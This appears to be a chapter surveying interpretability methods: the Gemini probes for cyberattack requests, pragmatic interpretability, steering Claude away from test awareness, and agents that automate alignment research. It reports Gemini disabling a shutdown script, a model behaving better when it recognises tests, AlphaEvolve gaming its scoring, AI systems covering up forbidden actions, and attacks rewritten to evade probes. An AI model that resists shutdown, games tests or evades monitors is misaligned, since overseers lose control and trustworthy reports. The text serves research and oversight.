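A shared tool can save other researchers months. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. The lens relies on matrices of slopes averaged over many positions in text, and some positions give slopes noisy enough to spoil the average. The new version sorts activations into groups, fits a separate matrix to each group and learns a weight for each matrix, which in practice mostly means ignoring the bad groups. In Ayonrinde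 and Lindsey's tests, it was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The result is still one matrix per layer, so people who use the old lens can swap in the new one. The code, the trained lenses and an online demonstration are public. Anthropic's team asks readers to treat such updates as preliminary results.

People who introduce a method have little incentive to make competing methods look good, so someone else often has to supply a strong baseline. Wu, Arora and colleagues included one in AxBench that simply prompts the model to bring up the concept. Prompting steered models better than any of the methods that edit activations, including SAEs.

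Stephen Casper and colleagues built an early test set with known answers in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden trigger that makes a network give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. The 16 attribution methods they tried often failed to reveal the triggers, even on images that contained them. The researchers knew what each attribution map should highlight because they had planted the triggers, so they didn't have to decide what a good map looks like. AuditBench later did something similar for language models with hidden habits.

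### Probes that watch for cyberattacks

Google has put one interpretability method, probes, into its products. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how they developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read every request, which can double the compute needed to answer it. A probe reuses activations that Gemini has already computed, and the best ones need less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that a second model would.

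A simple probe scores every token and averages the scores. This works on short prompts but not on long ones. Suppose an attacker hides 50 tokens of malicious instructions in 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, and the probe scores the malicious tokens 8 and all the others −1. The average is still about −1, so the prompt looks harmless. Taking the highest score instead catches the attack, but then any one of the 900,000 tokens in an innocent prompt of that length could set off a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise that takes a weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

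They trained most of the probes only on short prompts because adding long ones made training 22 times as expensive. The table shows how the designs performed on long prompts. The last column combines nine kinds of error, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Classifier | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Weighted error, all tests |
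|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe (learns how to weight tokens) | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 7.8% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Highest ten-token window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading each prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, but in their main results Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro are slightly ahead of every probe. Elsewhere they call the performance comparable, which is fairer given the wide error margins. Combining a probe with a language model may work better than using either alone. When Flash read only the prompts that the probe was unsure about, the error was lower than for Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins again overlap.

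The comparison among probes is more convincing than most in this field because Kramár and colleagues treated the old and new designs alike. They trained each design from 100 random seeds and kept the seed that did best on separate validation data. Choosing the best seed instead of a middling one typically lowered the test error by 0.3 percentage points. With middling seeds for both, replacing the averaging probe with the best design lowered the error from 6.4% to 2.5%, so luck with seeds can't explain the improvement.

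The probes remain easy to evade. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as part of a story, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. The work shows that a middle layer contains enough information to separate most attacks from ordinary coding requests, which is what a monitor needs, but it reveals little about how Gemini recognises an attack.

### Goals, proxy tasks and time limits

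Kramár and colleagues had an obvious target because Google needed to catch attacks cheaply, but most interpretability projects start without one. Several of the same researchers contributed to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025), which offers advice on finding a target and explains why Google DeepMind's team changed direction after its disappointing work on SAE reconstruction.

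They recommend starting from a goal that clearly matters for making advanced AI safe, such as finding evidence that a model is secretly working against its developers. Nobody can test this on future models, so researchers need a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. If success on the task would not make researchers believe they were closer to the goal, they need a different task. Reconstruction error, the team's old target for SAEs, fails this test.

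A proxy task can still mislead people who optimise for it too hard. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie. Nanda and colleagues therefore want researchers to keep asking how they could improve on their task without getting closer to the goal, and to replace the task when that happens.

Their next piece of advice is to try the simplest method first, even if it doesn't look inside the model. They had studied a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being shut down. The model was solving a series of maths problems in a computer terminal and had been told that it would shut down after asking for the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the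 shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. They stopped there, because they had their answer. (In later work by another group, some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not carry over to them.)

Nanda and colleagues suggest a time limit for projects that start from curiosity. They aim to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising, and they stop every few days to ask what they have learned. At the end, they suggest looking for a task on which the new insight makes a difference. Finding none after a real effort is a bad sign. They would allow one extension, with its own limit. Work that takes longer to produce feedback, such as developing new architectures, needs a longer limit.

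Nanda and colleagues are also wary of exploring in tiny language models such as GPT-2 small, or in models with planted behaviours, because findings there may be quirks that don't carry over to advanced systems. This caution conflicts somewhat with the need for known answers, which are easiest to get in artificial settings. They don't rule out projects in such settings, and they praise auditing games, for example, but they hold this kind of work to a higher standard.

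### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from test awareness

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, opened his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with a case from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one, so the tests were measuring this awareness more than alignment.

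Claude could recognise text written by a language model, which ruled out most easy ways of making the tests more realistic. A team led by Jack Lindsey instead subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from the model's activations and reran the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

The change shows that the original result was unreliable, but not that 8% is the right figure. The true rate could be higher, because steering removed only part of the problem, but it could also be lower. Nanda and colleagues point out that the vector might contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case steering could cause bad behaviour that the model would never show by itself. They don't think this happened, but they consider it important to check. One natural control is to steer with unrelated vectors of the same size. If these raised the rate as much, the cause would be the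 disturbance rather than the loss of awareness.

### Work that is neither useful nor explanatory

Research that aims at usefulness may produce a method that loses to a simple baseline, and if the researchers never tried to explain anything, the project won't improve understanding either. Yogesh made this complaint about NLAs, and it also applies to the activation-reading tools that lost to prompting on AuditBench. Even the Sonnet 4.5 case, a practical success, didn't explain how the model recognises a test.

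Nanda and colleagues answer that a proxy task can itself be a test of understanding. A researcher who thinks a mechanism causes a behaviour can predict what an intervention will do and then try it. In the shutdown case, if the model resisted because it was confused about priorities, a clearer instruction should have ended the resistance, and it did. This is a good answer as long as rival explanations predict a different result. A model that wanted to keep running but cared more about obeying explicit orders might also have complied with the new instruction, so the experiment does not fully rule out that explanation.

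Critics of the post also objected that important discoveries rarely come from working backwards from a practical goal, much as Ngo had argued against Marks's metric. Nanda and colleagues concede that this might be true and say their own team is divided on it. They want part of the field to keep pursuing basic science, but they think it already attracts more researchers than it should, because many find it the most appealing kind of work. Their claim about the balance is a judgement, since they admit it's hard to tell how many people are really trying to reverse-engineer networks.

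The demand for engineering standards predates this debate. In his 2023 series of posts, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, Casper argued that people should judge interpretability tools by whether they help engineers solve real problems. He thought the field relied too much on intuition, toy models and hand-picked examples. Advocates of actionable interpretability, who held a workshop at a major machine learning conference in 2025, similarly want findings to lead someone to build or train a model differently. The discovery of the mistranslated training examples behind Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers would meet that standard.

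### Exploring first and testing last

Lindsey, whose team steered Sonnet 4.5, uses objective tasks differently, according to Nanda and colleagues. He finds them useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. His team starts with an interesting question or behaviour and follows its curiosity, trying whatever might help, including features, probes, steering and writing the start of the model's answer for it. Once the researchers understand what is going on, they can often turn the insight into a practical task.

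Saving the task for the end has a statistical advantage, because a test that nobody looked at during the research can't have shaped the result. But it risks spending months on an idea that an early test would have ruled out. Nanda and colleagues consider Lindsey's team unusually successful at exploratory work, but expect that the reasons for its success don't apply to most of their readers.

By December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team had also moved towards more immediate goals. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of the mechanisms in neural networks, but now gives more weight to research that is likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its applied priorities are detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It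 also does basic research on how models think and how training generalises.

One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may stop working as a way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is the growing number of incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

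A comparison with a simple baseline can therefore go out of date. A method that reads activations might do worse than reading the written reasoning of today's models and still be worth improving. To study this now, Nanda and colleagues suggest that researchers agree not to read a model's outputs and show them only to a weaker model, as if the outputs were too advanced for people to judge.

### AI agents as hill-climbers

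Once a program can compute the score, an AI system can search for better designs. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, using the best versions as examples for the next ones. Starting from the attention probe, the system tried about 2,500 designs and closed about half of the gap in test error between that probe and the best possible one. Without being shown the researchers' designs, it arrived at probes that pick out the highest-scoring tokens.

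AlphaEvolve also exploited flaws in the scoring. Kramár and colleagues think that a large early improvement came mostly from lucky seeds, and the final designs improved less on test data than on validation data. In a separate search for prompts to get attacks past Gemini, the system sometimes made prompts so long they crashed the server, because the scoring program counted a missing reply as a success. The researchers recommend doing a short run first and tracking extra metrics that the search isn't optimising. If those metrics improve less than the score, they look for the fault and fix it before starting a longer run.

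In a larger experiment, agents did all the work of proposing and testing methods. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes how agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each failure. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and posted its score to a shared leaderboard. It kept trying for up to 48 hours.

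Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has achieved half of the possible improvement. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks, so an agent couldn't do well by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the others. With shares of 0.8 and 0.2 on two benchmarks, the geometric mean is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, and if the second share were zero, the mean would be too.

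The agents never saw the test questions. A separate model read their code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agents also had to describe each method in writing before seeing its result, so they could not invent a justification afterwards. A method didn't count if it clearly damaged the general abilities of the model it was applied to.

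For all ten failures, the top leaderboard method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. Methods that did well there also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which suggests that the variety of benchmarks mattered a lot.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is somewhat inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

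These agents improved models' behaviour without having to explain it, and explanations are harder to score. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay and colleagues (2026) compared agents' accounts of circuits with the published ones. They then asked Claude to describe the two-name circuit without running any experiments, and it listed the exact attention heads and what each one does, though during its analysis it had not mentioned recognising the circuit. For another circuit, which tracks entities in a text, it could guess an algorithm similar to the published one. So an agent can score well by remembering or guessing, and researchers can easily miss this unless they test for it. The risk is greater because people have analysed only a few circuits thoroughly. Comparing only the final explanations also gives no credit to an agent that revises its hypothesis after an experiment.

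*Agentic-imodels* (2026) applies a coding agent directly to interpretability methods. The agent repeatedly edits a regression model, which predicts a number from data, and checks two scores after every change. Its prompt forbids writing the answers to the interpretability tests into the code instead of building a real model. This instruction is a weaker safeguard than Chen and colleagues' code monitor because it depends on the agent's cooperation.

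*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that do SAE research on their own, and *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) includes a task in which agents improve SAEs, starting from SAEBench. The task's main target is better reconstruction at a given sparsity on held-out data. An improvement must also preserve the language model's behaviour, use more than a small fixed set of latents and hold for two families of models. These conditions rule out some easy ways to game the score, but the main target is still the one that DeepMind's team regretted, and agents can now optimise for it much faster.

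### What is left for people

Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Someone who plans to gain a few points on a public leaderboard will increasingly compete with agents at that price. They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. The experience with AlphaEvolve also suggests that people are needed for the benchmark work, because the researchers spent a lot of effort designing the scoring program and fixing its faults.

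Agents may soon build benchmarks too. Independent checks would still be useful, because an agent that writes both a method and its test can make the same mistake in both. People also have to decide which claims about a model they need tested, and that depends on how they plan to use the results.

### One project from claim to prediction

The following example illustrates the process with an invented project and numbers. Suppose an engineer notices that a chat model handles false assumptions inconsistently. Asked when Albert Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, the model sometimes objects that he won only one and sometimes makes up a year. She wants to know what determines which response it gives, and allows herself two weeks to see whether her idea has promise.

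She first writes down a claim that could turn out to be false: at layer 14, one direction in the activation at the end of the question encodes whether the question contains a false assumption, and the model uses this information in the computation that determines whether it objects.

Probe accuracy would be the easiest score, but it would only test whether the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, she collects 800 pairs of questions that differ in one name. One question in each pair is fair, like the same question asked about Marie Curie, who did win two Nobel Prizes. She keeps only pairs in which the model answers the fair question and objects to the other. For each pair, she copies the activation's value along the proposed direction from one question to the other and checks whether the model's behaviour switches. An edit that only stopped the model from objecting would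 succeed when she copies from the fair question to the other and fail when she copies the opposite way, so she uses the lower of the two success rates as her score.

Before she improves anything, she needs to know what a bad method and a simple method would score. As a random control, she shuffles the labels "true" and "false" among the questions and fits a direction to them, which scores 3%. Her baseline takes the average activation for each kind of question and subtracts one from the other. It needs no training and scores 41%. (If she wanted to detect false assumptions in a product, she would also have to beat a prompt that asks a model whether the question contains one.)

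She then repeats the whole procedure five times, with new seeds and new samples of questions, and finds a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The rule from Chanin's audit implies that the scores of two single runs must differ by about 8 points for the difference to mean much. If she averages five runs of each version, a difference of about 3 points is enough.

All her questions so far are about prizes and dates. She sets aside another collection about geography and medicine, in which the false assumption is sometimes in a subordinate clause. If her claim is right, neither the topic nor the grammar should matter. She decides not to look at these questions until she has chosen a final version.

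She starts optimising only now. An agent runs 40 versions once each, with different layers and training objectives. Even if all 40 were equally good, the top scorer would look about 4 points better than it is, because the highest of 40 random draws lies about 2.2 standard deviations above the average. She runs the top scorer and the baseline five more times on fresh questions about prizes and dates, then opens the held-out collection.

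| Method | Prizes and dates | Held-out topics |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 3% | 2% |
| Difference between averages | 41% | 38% |
| Best of 40 versions | 58% | 47% |

The optimised version is better on both, but the gain shrinks from 17 points to 9 on the new topics. Part of what the agent found was specific to questions about prizes and dates.

Last, she tests a prediction that the score did not cover. A false assumption usually combines things that people seldom mention together, so the direction might only record that a combination is unfamiliar. The two explanations make different predictions for obscure questions whose assumptions are true, so she writes 200 of these. If the direction records falsehood, its value should be low on nearly all of them, but it is high on 140, and the model wrongly objects to most of those. When she lowers the value, most of the objections disappear.

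The model does use the direction, but she was wrong about what it records. Raising the score further would never have revealed this, because in every pair the true combination was also the more familiar one. If the revised claim is right, a short passage mentioning the obscure fact before the question should lower the value and lead the model to answer. The same passage should not affect an earlier version of the model that never objects to anything.
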